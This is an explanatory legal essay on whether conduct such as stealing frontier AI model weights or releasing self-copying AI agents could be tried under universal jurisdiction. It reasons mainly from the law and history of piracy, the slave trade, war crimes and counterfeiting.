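# Could some AI harms be tried as crimes under universal jurisdiction?

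## How a state gets the right to try a crime

A state can normally try a crime only if the crime happened on its territory, the offender or victim is its national, or the crime threatened its interests. Universal jurisdiction is the right to try a crime without any of these links. Piracy is the old exception to the normal rule, and a few other crimes now qualify too. The fourth Restatement, a digest of US foreign-relations law excerpted in the casebook chapter *Universality Principle*, lists piracy, slave trading, torture, genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and some terrorist acts, but no computer crimes.

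Three kinds of conduct involving artificial intelligence might be added to the list of crimes under universal jurisdiction: stealing the weights of a frontier model, releasing AI agents that copy themselves, and attacking infrastructure with AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and its weights are the numbers it consists of, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on computers with little supervision. Each kind of conduct could also be given a weaker status, under which a treaty would require its parties either to try suspects themselves or to hand them over to a state that will. Few authors have argued directly for either status, so most of the reasoning is by analogy from the law on pirates, hijackers, torturers and ordinary hackers.

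### Making law, trying people, arresting them

A state's jurisdiction consists of its power to legislate (make conduct a crime), to adjudicate (try people for that crime in its courts), and to enforce (for example, by having its police search a house or arrest a suspect). O'Keefe (2004), in *Universal Jurisdiction*, argues that in criminal cases the limits on adjudication follow from the limits on the other two powers. Criminal courts apply only their own state's law, so they can try only conduct that the legislature was entitled to make a crime. They are also organs of the state, like the police, so they need a foreign country's consent to sit there.

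A state can make laws about conduct abroad more freely than it can enforce them there. A parliament can forbid its citizens to commit murder anywhere in the world, and passing that law does not by itself intrude on anyone. But an arrest involves using force in a particular place, and each state has exclusive authority over the use of force on its own territory. Except in a few situations of armed conflict, police therefore need another state's consent to act on its territory. States sometimes give it. The Schengen rules let European police pursue a suspect across a border in some conditions, and a 1998 agreement between the British and Dutch governments let a Scottish court sit in the Netherlands for the Lockerbie bombing trial.

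The same limit applies to computers. *Sovereignty and jurisdiction*, a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, treats unauthorised access to computers in a foreign country as a violation of that country's sovereignty, even when the purpose is to trace or stop an attack.

O'Keefe uses two invented states to distinguish the power to make criminal law from the power to enforce it. Hernia passes a law against whistling in Dyspepsia, then arrests a Dyspepsian whistler who has come to Hernia on holiday. The arrest is a lawful use of enforcement power because it happens in Hernia, but Hernia had no right to criminalise whistling in Dyspepsia. If Dyspepsian police instead cross into Hernia to seize a Dyspepsian who committed murder at home, their law covers the murder but the arrest is unlawful. Universal jurisdiction concerns only the first power. It widens the range of conduct that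 a state's criminal law may cover, but gives its police no new power to act abroad.

### The ordinary bases

The American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists five bases on which a state may apply its law to conduct: territory, the offender's nationality, the victim's nationality, the protective principle and universality. A state needs only one. Several states can have jurisdiction over the same act, each on a different basis, and generally none of them has to exercise it.

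Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. A state may punish crimes on its soil, whoever commits them. Chatham House, the London policy institute, includes crimes that begin abroad and are completed inside the state, such as a killing by a parcel bomb posted from another country. The effects doctrine also covers offences that had no element inside the state but caused harm there. O'Keefe reports little objection to using the doctrine against foreign conspiracies to import drugs, but a great deal when states used it against foreign business cartels.

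A state may also punish its own nationals for what they do abroad. Jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality, called passive personality, took longer to be accepted. O'Keefe judged it generally permissible by 2004. Scher-Zagier, in *Jurisdictional Creep*, still describes it as historically more controversial than jurisdiction based on territory or the offender's nationality, and notes that the UN cybercrime convention of December 2024 authorises it.

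The protective principle lets a state try foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security or essential functions. The classic examples are counterfeiting its currency and plotting to kill its head of state. Chatham House suggests that the principle could extend to some cyber operations, because weaknesses in one country's digital systems can endanger the security of others, but states have not settled the question.

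### Universal jurisdiction and the duty to prosecute or extradite

O'Keefe defines universal jurisdiction as the power to apply criminal law to conduct that had no other accepted link to the state at the time. Boe (2024), in *Rethinking Universal Criminal Jurisdiction*, adds that it is limited to particular crimes, whereas the traditional bases generally are not. A state may punish its citizens for shoplifting abroad as well as for murder, for example. The protective principle is an exception, as it also covers only certain offences. Whether a state with no link to the conduct may hold a trial therefore depends on the crime. The permission can come from customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. On some views, it can also come from a treaty.

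As used here, the prosecute-or-extradite duty always comes from a treaty. Its most common wording dates from the 1970 Hague convention on aircraft hijacking, which requires the state where a suspect is found to submit the case to its prosecutors unless it extradites the suspect (hands them to another state for trial). About three-quarters of the conventions with such a duty drafted since 1970 follow that wording, according to *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014), the final report of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. To comply, a state must first make the conduct a crime and give its courts jurisdiction over suspects whose only link to the state is their presence there. When a suspect appears, the state must investigate and secure custody. Its prosecutors need not bring charges, but they must weigh the evidence as they would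 for any serious ordinary offence.

Universal jurisdiction is a permission that a state never has to use, whereas under the treaty duty, a party that finds a suspect on its territory and does nothing has broken the treaty. The duty binds only the parties, while a permission under customary law is open to every state. The duty also applies to states that do have a link to the crime. If a hijacker flees home, for example, the home state can satisfy the treaty by trying its own citizen on the basis of nationality, without relying on universal jurisdiction. The International Law Commission identifies the one situation in which the two overlap, where the crime happened abroad and the state holding the suspect has no link to it. A state that prosecutes under the treaty in that situation is exercising universal jurisdiction.

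Some lawyers reject that last step. Rosalyn Higgins, later president of the International Court of Justice, and the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese held that a power open only to treaty parties is not universal jurisdiction proper. O'Keefe replies that the power is the same whatever its source, since the state applies its law without any of the usual links. The practical question behind this dispute over the name is whether a party may try a national of a state that never joined the treaty. Cassese thought it arguable that it may not, unless customary law already prohibits the crime or the act took place in a party's territory or against its nationals. A treaty on AI offences would face this problem immediately if it left out a major AI power. Governments have not agreed on where universal jurisdiction ends either. According to the United Nations' *The scope and application of the principle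 of universal jurisdiction*, the General Assembly asked a working group at its 2026 session to consider how universal jurisdiction differs from related concepts.

### One hacker and six states

Suppose a hacker who is a citizen of state A sits in state B and uses a server in state C to shut down a hospital in state D. A patient who is a citizen of state E dies. State F has no connection to these events.

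| State | Link to the crime | Basis for a trial |
|---|---|---|
| A | The hacker is its citizen | Offender's nationality |
| B | The hacker acted there | Territory |
| C | The attack used a server there | Territory, but open to argument |
| D | The hospital failed and the patient died there | Territory; perhaps also the protective principle |
| E | The dead patient was its citizen | Victim's nationality (passive personality) |
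| F | None | Universal jurisdiction only |

C has the weakest of the five claims. The International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes and similar offences, has only territorial and nationality jurisdiction unless the Security Council refers a case. Its prosecutor's office has said that the mere passage of data through a country would not be enough for jurisdiction, and Chatham House reads the court's case law the same way. National laws can be broader. Tanzania's Cybercrimes Act of 2015, which UNODC quotes, covers offences by anyone, anywhere, who uses a computer system located in Tanzania. If the hacker broke into the server in C before using it, C would seem to have a complete offence of its own to try, whatever happened afterwards at the hospital.

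E has a claim only because the patient happened to be its citizen. D barely needs the protective principle, because the shutdown and the death both happened on its territory.

Suppose the hacker then takes a holiday in F. F's police may arrest the hacker there, as the Hernian police could arrest the whistler, but that does not mean F's courts may hold a trial. O'Keefe insists that the link must exist when the offender acts, because otherwise people would face punishment under a law that did not bind them at the time. The hacker's later arrival in F cannot turn an attack on D into a crime on F's territory. A broadly worded statute would not solve F's problem either. A clause in Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act of 1997, also quoted by UNODC, extends the Act to persons of any nationality, outside as well as within Malaysia. Read alone, the clause requires no link, but it shows only what Malaysia's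 legislature has claimed, and other states may still dispute its right to do so.

F can extradite the hacker to any of the other five states that asks, if F's own law allows. To try the hacker itself, F needs universal jurisdiction, which doesn't cover ordinary hacking, even when someone dies. Chatham House considers a very similar case in which a military commander in one state uses a network in a second to launch ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays) against the healthcare system of a third, and hundreds of civilians die. If that attack amounts to a war crime or a crime against humanity, F may claim a right to try the commander, even if the code is identical to the hacker's.

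Whether F could act before the suspect arrives is disputed. In the *Arrest Warrant* case of 2002, about a Belgian warrant for a Congolese minister, three judges of the International Court of Justice treated universal jurisdiction as more objectionable when the suspect is absent. O'Keefe thinks they confused the two powers. He argues that if F's law may cover the crime, F may issue a warrant and ask B for extradition, just as D may. His argument is logical, but he acknowledges that state practice was too sparse to settle the matter. Even if F has the right to act, it may be unwilling to. According to Chatham House, around 106 states provide for universal jurisdiction over at least one international crime, but some of them require the suspect's presence or another connection. Argentina requires neither, but it has issued guidelines instructing its prosecutors to look for a link such as residence.

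### Custody and evidence

Five of the six states in the example have at least an arguable claim without universal jurisdiction. The same is true of most cross-border computer crime, because the offender, the machines and the victims are usually in different countries, each with its own basis for jurisdiction. Prosecutors can also bring charges when the link to their own country is slight. In *US v Stigal*, American prosecutors charged defendants with hacking computers of the Ukrainian government and of governments that supported it. Chatham House observes that they did not spell out the jurisdictional basis in the indictment, though they mentioned that the group also probed websites on servers in Maryland maintained by a US agency.

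States more often lack custody of the suspect than the right to try him. In November 2026 a Kazakh national appeared before a federal court in Tennessee on charges that he took part in a ransomware conspiracy against American hospitals and schools, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026). The United States had a territorial claim from the start because the victims were on its soil, but it could not bring him to court until Italy handed him over. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) reports three more extraditions in separate cases over one summer.

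Evidence is also in short supply. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and Europol, its police agency, warned in a joint 2019 report that investigators may no longer be able to establish where the offender, the criminal infrastructure or the electronic evidence is. *Europol & Eurojust Publish New Edition of Cybercrime Report* (Riehle, 2025) summarises a later edition, which still lists lost data, anonymisation services and obstacles to international cooperation. A trial in F would make these problems worse, since F is further from the witnesses and the logs than any of the other states and has less reason to pay for the investigation.

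Historically, states in F's position have also played a small part. *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction* (2025), a review of almost all universal jurisdiction cases over two hundred years, found that in the overwhelming majority the prosecuting state had a direct connection with the offence. States relied on universal jurisdiction when a legal or practical obstacle prevented them from using the ordinary bases. This suggests that it would have a narrow use for computer crime, when F is holding the hacker and A to E either do not want a trial or cannot obtain extradition. If the hacker stays in B and its government refuses extradition, the police of A, C, D and E cannot make an arrest, and giving F jurisdiction as well changes nothing until the hacker travels.

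## Why any state may try a pirate

Piracy is the one crime that a state with no link to the act has long had a recognised right to try. People who want foreign courts to try a new crime therefore usually begin their argument with piracy. Its legal definition is now fairly settled, but lawyers still disagree about why states made an exception for it, and the reason affects which other crimes can be treated the same way.

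### The elements of piracy

Article 101 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines piracy, and the United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS* reproduces the definition. In its main form, piracy is an illegal act of violence, detention or plunder that the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft commit for private ends. The act must take place on the high seas and be directed against another ship or aircraft, or against people or property on board.

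Robbery and ransom are plainly private ends, but political violence is harder to classify. On one view, attackers who want to change a government's policy fall outside the definition, while on another, every end is private unless a state authorised the attack. American courts have leaned towards the second, broader reading. In *The Malek Adhel* (1844), the Supreme Court held that an attack could be piratical whether the motive was plunder, hatred or revenge. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that Sea Shepherd, a group that rammed Japanese whaling ships, was acting for private ends even though it wanted to save whales.

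The ship must also be private, so a warship under its government's orders cannot commit piracy. Article 102 makes an exception only for a government ship whose crew has mutinied and taken control.

The main clause requires a second vessel too, so passengers who seize the ship they are travelling on are not pirates under it. The Palestinian gunmen who took over the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985 had boarded as passengers. Another clause, which does not mention a second vessel, covers attacks on ships, people or property in a place outside any state's jurisdiction. The drafters meant places such as an unclaimed island, and little land of that kind remains.

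For this purpose the high seas begin where a state's territorial waters end, at most twelve nautical miles from the coast. The same robbery closer to shore is "armed robbery at sea", which is the coastal state's responsibility. The International Law Commission adopted separate definitions of the two crimes in draft articles that it is still preparing, and its drafting committee gave an interim report in July 2026 (Fife, 2026, *Prevention and Repression of Piracy and Armed Robbery at Sea*). Some lawyers consider the definition of piracy too narrow for present needs. The Institut de Droit International (2023), an association of international lawyers, discussed whether to recommend broadening it and noted that this would require amending the Convention.

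The definition also applies to states that are not party to the Convention. Petrig writes in *Piracy* (2015) that the Convention's piracy articles have become customary international law, and the Commission takes the same view of article 101. The United States never ratified the Convention, but its courts use article 101 as evidence of the customary rule.

National laws can define piracy more broadly than international law does. British law, for example, has counted slave trading on the high seas as piracy since the early nineteenth century (Shearer, *Piracy*, 2017). Such a definition does not bind other countries. The law professor Eugene Kontorovich points out in *The Piracy Analogy* (2004) that software "piracy" is unrelated to the international crime. Stealing an AI model's weights would likewise not become piracy under international law just because a legislature called it that.

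### From robbery to violence, and from ship to shore

The older definition of piracy was simply robbery on the high seas, and Justice Joseph Story adopted it in *United States v. Smith* (1820). Thomas Smith was a crewman on a privateer, a private ship licensed by a government to seize enemy vessels. In 1819 he and others mutinied, took a different ship and sailed it without a licence. They plundered a Spanish vessel, and an American court tried Smith under a statute that punished "piracy, as defined by the law of nations". The legal question was whether the law of nations defined the crime clearly enough for a criminal trial. Story held that it did, and collected scores of authorities in a long footnote.

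Article 101 is broader than the definition of piracy in *Smith* because it covers violence without robbery. The difference mattered in 2010, when Somali men in two incidents fired on US Navy ships and stole nothing. One federal judge in Virginia followed *Smith* and dismissed the piracy charge. Another held that the definition had changed since 1820 and let a piracy conviction stand, and the appeals court agreed with the second judge in *United States v. Dire* (2012). Kelly (2013) argues in *The Pre-History of Piracy as a Crime & Its Definitional Odyssey* that the definition has fluctuated for centuries with the methods of pirates and the power of states.

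Article 101 also covers people who incite piracy or intentionally facilitate it. Ali Mohamed Ali, a Somali, had negotiated the ransom for a Danish-owned, Bahamian-flagged ship that pirates had captured in the Gulf of Aden. In *United States v. Ali* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a helper can be guilty without acting on the high seas, because the clause on facilitation, unlike the clause on the attack itself, does not mention the high seas. But the court rejected a charge of conspiracy to commit piracy, since article 101 does not cover a mere agreement. A jury later acquitted Ali of piracy.

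Under the court's reasoning, a financier or negotiator who never leaves land can be guilty of a crime that any state may try. The attack must still take place at sea, but the helper may act entirely within another state's territory.

### What the seizing state may do

Article 105 allows every state to seize a pirate ship on the high seas, arrest the people on board and take the property. The seizing state's courts may then decide the penalties. Only warships, military aircraft and clearly marked government vessels may make the seizure. A state that seizes a ship without adequate grounds is liable to the ship's flag state (the state where it is registered) for the damage.

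These rules combine two powers that O'Keefe separates, making criminal law and enforcing it. *Jurisdiction over Maritime Piracy in International Law* (Massarella, 2013) also treats piracy as involving both making criminal law and enforcing it at sea. A navy can board a pirate ship without the flag state's permission because no state has territorial authority over the high seas.

None of this obliges a state to hold a trial. The United Nations' *Piracy Under International Law* notes that article 100 requires states to cooperate "to the fullest possible extent" against piracy. Article 105, however, only permits them to prosecute. Navies off Somalia often let suspects go. Jack Lang, the UN's adviser on piracy there, reported in 2011 that more than nine in ten of those captured had gone free.

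Article 105 mentions only the courts of the state that made the seizure. During the Somali crisis, European warships handed many suspects to Kenya and other countries in the region for trial. The article does not provide for such transfers, so those trials seem to need another basis, most obviously the customary rule that any state may try a pirate.

### Four explanations

The most common explanation is that piracy was so heinous that no state could object when another punished it. Kelly links universal jurisdiction to how heinous the act is. If that is correct, the case for universal jurisdiction is even stronger for crimes such as genocide.

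At least one state could nearly always try a pirate on ordinary grounds, because a ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, and both the pirates and their victims usually have a nationality. This weakens the argument, made by others, that a special rule is needed because pirates operate where no state rules and there might otherwise be nobody to try them. Murder on the high seas happens in the same place, yet it did not become a universal crime. The difficulty was in policing, because the seas were vast, navies were expensive and pirates could disappear among uninhabited islands.

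A third explanation is that piracy harms every trading state. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, compared punishing pirates to self-defence, since any nation's ships could be next. In practice, many pirates attacked the ships of only a few countries. A state also has more reason to protect its own trade than trade in general. If France pays to try pirates who attack only British ships, Britain gets most of the benefit. Letting more states try pirates does not give any of them a reason to pay for a trial.

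The remaining explanation is that pirates have left every state's protection. Blackstone wrote that the pirate had renounced the benefits of society and government, and in *United States v. Klintock* (1820) Chief Justice John Marshall held that a pirate crew had thrown off its national character. This was a legal fiction. Klintock was an American citizen, and under article 104 of the modern Convention even a pirate ship may keep its nationality. The fiction still has a practical basis, because a government is unlikely to quarrel with another state over a robber who defied its laws. The victims' government might object, however, if it wanted to hold the trial itself.

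### Kontorovich's argument against heinousness

In *The Piracy Analogy*, Kontorovich argues that exceptional heinousness was not the reason any state could try pirates. He accepts that genocide and torture are heinous, but rejects the inference that any state may try them because they are at least as heinous as piracy. Israel's Supreme Court relied on the comparison with piracy when it upheld the conviction of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in 1962. An American appeals court also used the comparison in *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980), a civil suit over torture in Paraguay.

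He starts from the older definitions of piracy, which agreed on three elements: the act took place on the high seas, it involved stealing, and no state had permitted it. Apart from where it happened and the lack of state permission, piracy was ordinary robbery.

From the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, governments licensed the same conduct by issuing letters of marque, which allowed private ships to capture merchant vessels. Kontorovich describes these as easy to get, often for little more than a bond. A captured privateer eventually went home, while a pirate could hang for the same acts. In many piracy trials nobody disputed the robbery, and the defendant's life depended on whether his licence was valid. Such a licence is no defence to genocide, and Kontorovich argues that a document from a minor official could not have made robbery at sea lawful if people had found the act itself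 abhorrent.

Courts did not rank robbery among the worst crimes. In *United States v. Palmer* (1818), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a statute imposed death for robbery at sea, when federal law did not impose it for robbery on land. Justice William Johnson objected that a whole crew might hang for stealing one chicken. Chief Justice Marshall upheld the harsher reading, but without arguing that robbery was worse at sea.

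Universal jurisdiction did not cover some acts that people considered worse than piracy. Emer de Vattel, a leading eighteenth-century writer on the law of nations, condemned the killing of civilians in war, yet Kontorovich finds that only the states of the offenders or the victims could try it. In *United States v. Furlong* (1820), Justice Johnson wrote that any nation could try robbery at sea, but not murder at sea. Kontorovich concludes that heinousness cannot explain why any state could try pirates, since an exception based on heinousness would have covered these worse crimes first.

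In his view, the old description of pirates as *hostis humani generis*, enemies of all mankind, does not support the heinousness theory, because it states the legal result, that any nation may punish them, without giving the reason. The court in *The Ambrose Light* (1885) doubted that any pirates had ever attacked all ships alike.

The evidence about privateers is the strongest part of his case, but a state's permission can change how people judge an act. A soldier may lawfully kill in battle where a private person would be guilty of murder, and nobody infers from this that murder is a minor crime. The comparison with genocide shows that permission does not excuse everything, but it does not prove that people thought lightly of unlicensed robbery. It is harder to explain why the rule left out other crimes, such as murder at sea, if heinousness was sufficient.

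Kontorovich limits his conclusion to history. He argues that supporters of universal jurisdiction over atrocities need a justification other than piracy, not that such jurisdiction is undesirable.

### Six features of piracy

In a companion article, *A Positive Theory of Universal Jurisdiction* (2004), Kontorovich lists six features that did make piracy suitable. Together, they made it unlikely that a trial in one state would anger another. The last column below, which compares these features with piracy law today, is an inference from the treaty and the cases, not part of his list.

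| Feature | Why it reduced conflict | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pirates were private actors who had given up state protection | A trial did not challenge any government's policy | Yes, since article 101 requires a private ship and private ends |
| They acted on the high seas, where enforcement was hard | States welcomed help with policing | Yes for attacks, but since *Ali* helpers may act on land |
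| They harmed or threatened many nations | Other states gained from the trial | Largely, since ships, crews and cargoes come from many countries |
| Every nation treated piracy as a crime | Nobody disputed that it was wrong | Yes in principle, though some states have lacked a piracy statute |
| Every nation imposed the same penalty, death | It mattered less which state held the trial | No |
| The offence was narrow and precise | Prosecutors had little room for political use | Less than in 1820, because the definition is wider |

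Kontorovich thinks the identical penalty mattered because one state's verdict on a universal crime bars a second trial elsewhere. If penalties differ, a lenient court can permanently prevent a stricter one from trying the case. That risk now exists, since American law requires life imprisonment for piracy, while a Rotterdam court gave five Somali pirates five years each in 2010. States have nevertheless kept universal jurisdiction over piracy, which suggests that identical penalties were helpful but not necessary.

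Kontorovich also sketches a narrower, modern form of universal jurisdiction, based on what he thinks piracy really had in common with other crimes. It would cover groups without state backing, such as militias in collapsed states or terrorists with no clear tie to a government. Their victims would also have to come from many countries, making it hard to decide which state had the best claim to jurisdiction. The amount of harm they did would not be enough by itself.

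### Chadwick's reply

Mark Chadwick, in *Theorising Universal Jurisdiction*, concedes that robbery at sea is not comparable to genocide, but he thinks the analogy can be repaired by looking at how attitudes to pirates changed. For centuries European monarchs tolerated pirates as a reserve of fighters for the next war. In the early eighteenth century governments began to see them as a threat to trade and to the authority of the state. At Captain William Kidd's trial in London in 1701, pirates were called enemies to all mankind. Four years later a Scottish court trying another captain, Thomas Green, declared that all mankind had an interest in pursuing pirates wherever they could be found.

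Chadwick argues that piracy became heinous because it threatened the order of trading states, whereas genocide is heinous because it attacks human beings whom modern law sets out to protect. In his view, universal jurisdiction is a common response to whatever endangers the international community's most important interests at the time. He traces this older attitude to piracy through the 1932 Harvard draft convention on piracy into the Law of the Sea Convention.

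Chadwick's account explains the angry language better than Kontorovich's does, but it does not answer the objection about privateers. States kept licensing attacks on merchant ships long after Kidd's trial, and did not generally renounce the practice until 1856. Chadwick could reply that the pirate's real offence was defying the state, which a licensed captain did not do. That would bring him close to Kontorovich's point about offenders who give up state protection.

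The two trials are also weak evidence that courts tried pirates whose cases had no link to the court's own country. Kidd was a subject of the English king and had sailed under his commission, and Green was accused of attacking a Scottish ship. Both courts could claim to act for mankind, but each one's country had a stake in the case.

Their disagreement matters most for crimes that do not exist yet. Under Chadwick's theory, states could extend universal jurisdiction to any offence they came to regard as a threat to a vital common interest. Under Kontorovich's, they would also have to consider who commits the offence and whether a government is likely to defend the offender.

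### Who has tried pirates

Alfred Rubin, a historian of piracy law, found fewer than five cases in three hundred years in which a court relied on universal jurisdiction over pirates. Kontorovich warns that this count may be too low, because courts in remote ports often left no published reports and navies sometimes hanged pirates at sea without a trial. Even so, writers have discussed the rule far more often than courts have used it.

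*An Empirical Examination of Universal Jurisdiction for Piracy* (2010), by Kontorovich and Steven Art, compared pirate attacks reported from 1998 to 2009 with prosecutions that depended on universal jurisdiction. States brought such prosecutions in fewer than 1.5% of the clear cases of piracy on the high seas. This figure does not show how many suspects navies could have caught, because an attack whose perpetrators escaped counts the same as one whose perpetrators a navy released.

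The wave of attacks off Somalia produced many more trials. Garrod (2019), in *The Emergence of “Universal Jurisdiction” in Response to Somali Piracy*, examined the laws of 85 states and looked for connections between the attacks and the 23 states that prosecuted 1,248 suspects over ten years from 2006. Thirteen states that had sent warships tried 22% of the suspects, for attacks that had harmed their own ships, warships, nationals or shipping companies. Ten states in the region tried the other 78%. Somalia, the suspects' home country, tried 43% of this regional group. For the remaining 57%, the regional state either had its own close connection to the attack or acted for a naval power under an agreement that brought it money or other benefits.

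Garrod concludes that universal jurisdiction in the usual sense does not exist in customary law, even for piracy. In his view, a state needs a real connection to a piracy case but, unlike with a crime on land, does not have to prove that connection in court. He proposes calling this "no proof of a nexus jurisdiction".

Garrod's numbers are more persuasive than his conclusion. The 57% comes to roughly 550 people, or 44% of all the suspects. Some of them were tried in a state acting for another, and Garrod counts the other state's connection to the attack as sufficient. Under O'Keefe's definition, Kenya exercises universal jurisdiction when it tries Somalis who attacked a German ship, regardless of who pays for the trial. Payment may explain why Kenya agreed to hold the trial, but it does not give Kenya a connection to the attack.

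Kontorovich's later review, *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction*, avoids this difficulty by separating a state's interest in a case from its formal right to try it. The review covered atrocities as well as piracy. The connections it found between prosecuting states and offences were often ones that the ordinary bases of jurisdiction do not recognise or that prosecutors could not easily prove.

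In older piracy cases, pirates hid the nationality of ships, and universal jurisdiction let a court proceed when a link to the prosecuting state probably existed but was hard to prove. In recent cases, the obstacle was often registration. If a company's ship flies another country's flag, the company's home state has no flag jurisdiction over an attack on the ship, but it can prosecute under universal jurisdiction. Naval powers paid for another group of cases, tried in regional courts, which Kontorovich fairly calls "universality for hire".

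Garrod and Kontorovich both find that states rarely try pirates who have not harmed them unless somebody else pays. Garrod concludes that the rule allowing any state to try a pirate does not exist, while Kontorovich thinks it exists because it is useful to states with interests to protect.

There is stronger evidence that governments accept the rule than that they use it without a motive of their own. In a 2011 resolution, the UN Security Council recognised piracy as subject to universal jurisdiction. Garrod thinks the Council adopted this mistake from scholars, but states have had ample opportunity to reject the rule and have not done so. Piracy remains a good precedent for a shared right to hold trials, but it gives little reason to expect a state like F to use that right when the crime has not harmed it.

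## How other crimes were opened to foreign courts

Most crimes other than piracy that fall under universal jurisdiction came under it after 1945, through customary law or treaties. Governments built up customary law on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes by condemning these acts, passing laws against them and occasionally holding trials. For hijacking and similar crimes, they signed treaties that require each party to try suspects or extradite them. Some crimes, including torture, are covered by both customary law and treaties.

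### Crimes that became universal by custom

Customary law requires both general practice by states and their acceptance of the rule as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Practice includes not only trials but also statutes, military manuals, diplomatic protests and votes at the United Nations.

The International Court of Justice held in *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)* (2012) that the ban on torture is part of customary law. The case concerned Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad who had taken refuge in Senegal. The Court relied on the many international instruments that prohibit torture, the domestic laws of almost all states, and the regular condemnation of torture in national and international bodies. Nearly all of this evidence is what governments say and enact, and the Court found it enough to establish the rule. Governments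 that still torture people usually deny it instead of claiming a right to do it, and their denials support the rule.

A ban on a crime under customary international law does not determine which courts may try it. The 1948 Genocide Convention provides for trials in the state where the genocide happened or before an international court, and does not mention other states' courts. The 1988 statute that implemented the convention in the United States covered only genocide committed there or by an American. In 2007, Congress extended the law to foreigners present in the country, even if the crime had no American link. Kontorovich, writing on SCOTUSblog, concludes that even for genocide, universal jurisdiction was a separate and later decision. The 2007 statute is state practice, because Congress openly claimed a power that other governments could have disputed.

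Governments first tried to open war crimes to foreign courts by treating them like piracy. Alcaide Fernández (2012), in *Hostes humani generis*, describes a treaty signed at Washington in 1922 that would have let any power try people who broke its rules on submarine warfare "as if for an act of piracy". It never came into force because France did not ratify it. In 1937 several states declared that submarine attacks on merchant ships during the Spanish Civil War were piratical, but they did not provide for punishing the crews.

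The Allied trials at Nuremberg and Tokyo after the Second World War held individuals criminally responsible under international law. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 then required every party to search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes, whatever their nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another party for trial. Almost every state has joined the conventions, so it is hard to tell how much of foreign courts' power to try war crimes comes from the treaties and how much from customary international law.

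Israel's trial of Adolf Eichmann in 1961 went further still, since Israel had not existed when he committed his crimes. According to *The Enforcement of Universal Jurisdiction* (Sanders, 2021), neither Germany nor Argentina, where he was living, had shown any intention of prosecuting him. Israeli agents kidnapped him in 1960. Argentina complained to the UN Security Council, but its complaint was about the kidnapping, which breached the limits on enforcement that O'Keefe describes.

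Customary law does not seem to require states to hold the trials it permits. Belgium, which wanted Senegal to try Habré or hand him over, also argued that customary law obliged Senegal to act on the charges of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Court declined to rule on this claim because it found that the two governments had no dispute about it when Belgium sued. Judge Abraham would have ruled on the claim and rejected it. He found no customary rule that requires a state with no link to these crimes to prosecute them, even when the suspect is on its territory.

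### The slave trade

Britain spent more than a century trying to have the slave trade treated as piracy, and largely failed. In 1815 eight powers declared at Vienna that the trade was repugnant to humanity and universal morality, but provided no means of enforcing a ban. Most of them signed a treaty in London in 1841 that equated slave trading with piracy and committed them to punish it. Alcaide Fernández reports that by 1882 more than fifty bilateral agreements allowed searches of suspected slave ships on the high seas, whatever flag they flew.

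A general treaty concluded at Brussels in 1890 added rules on searching and detaining ships. It also set up an office in Brussels and Zanzibar to exchange information, the first body created to monitor a treaty. These arrangements let navies interfere with foreign ships only because the states concerned had consented. Early in the nineteenth century, English and American courts had refused to let one country's navy seize another's slave ships without such consent.

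When governments negotiated a general convention against slavery in 1926, Britain twice proposed treating the slave trade at sea as piracy. The other delegations refused, although Britain would have settled for a right to stop and search ships without seizing them. Each party promised to act only in its own territorial waters and on ships flying its own flag. Britain tried again, and failed, during the negotiations for a supplementary convention in 1956. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign vessel it reasonably suspects of slave trading, but no article gives the warship's state the power to try the crew, a power that article 105 grants over pirates.

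Alcaide Fernández concludes that this body of law does not recognise universal jurisdiction, but the Restatement's list, which Open Casebook's *United States v. Yunis* also quotes, includes the slave trade. This may be partly because enslavement can now also be a crime against humanity, which qualifies for the list on different grounds.

Heinousness alone does not seem to have been enough to open a crime to foreign courts. Governments had condemned the slave trade in the strongest moral terms since 1815, yet in 1926 they still would not let foreign navies search their ships for slaves. They were protecting their shipping, and perhaps also their colonies. Alcaide Fernández notes that the Brussels treaty also served the colonial powers' territorial and commercial ambitions.

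### Cooperation against forged money

Three years after the slavery convention, about thirty states signed the *International Convention for the Suppression of Counterfeiting Currency* (1929), whose text the U.S. Department of State reproduces. Counterfeiting can harm any country, though it is not an atrocity. A forger in one state can print the money of a second and spend it in a third. The signatories included the United States and the Soviet Union, which had no diplomatic relations at the time.

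The state whose money was forged could already claim jurisdiction under the protective principle, but the state where the forger worked might have had little interest in protecting foreign currency. Article 5 addresses this by barring states from punishing the forgery of foreign money more lightly than the forgery of their own, even if the other state does not do the same in return.

Amnesty International (2001) overstates what the states agreed when it classes counterfeiting among the crimes for which treaties provided universal jurisdiction before the Second World War. Article 9 of the counterfeiting treaty covers foreigners who counterfeited money abroad, but only in countries whose law already allows, as a general rule, prosecution of offences committed abroad. Even there, the duty to prosecute arises only if another country has requested extradition and the state holding the suspect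 cannot grant it, for a reason unconnected with the offence. Under Article 17, joining the treaty does not affect a state's position on criminal jurisdiction in general.

The convention is better described as cooperative jurisdiction, in which states share or enforce each other's claims to try a crime without opening it to every state. Its most detailed provisions concern police work. Each country was to have a central office for counterfeiting investigations. These offices were to write directly to each other and exchange cancelled specimens of new banknotes, technical descriptions of forgeries, and counterfeiters' fingerprints and movements. Courts could send requests for evidence directly to foreign courts, and the country that carried out a request could charge only for experts.

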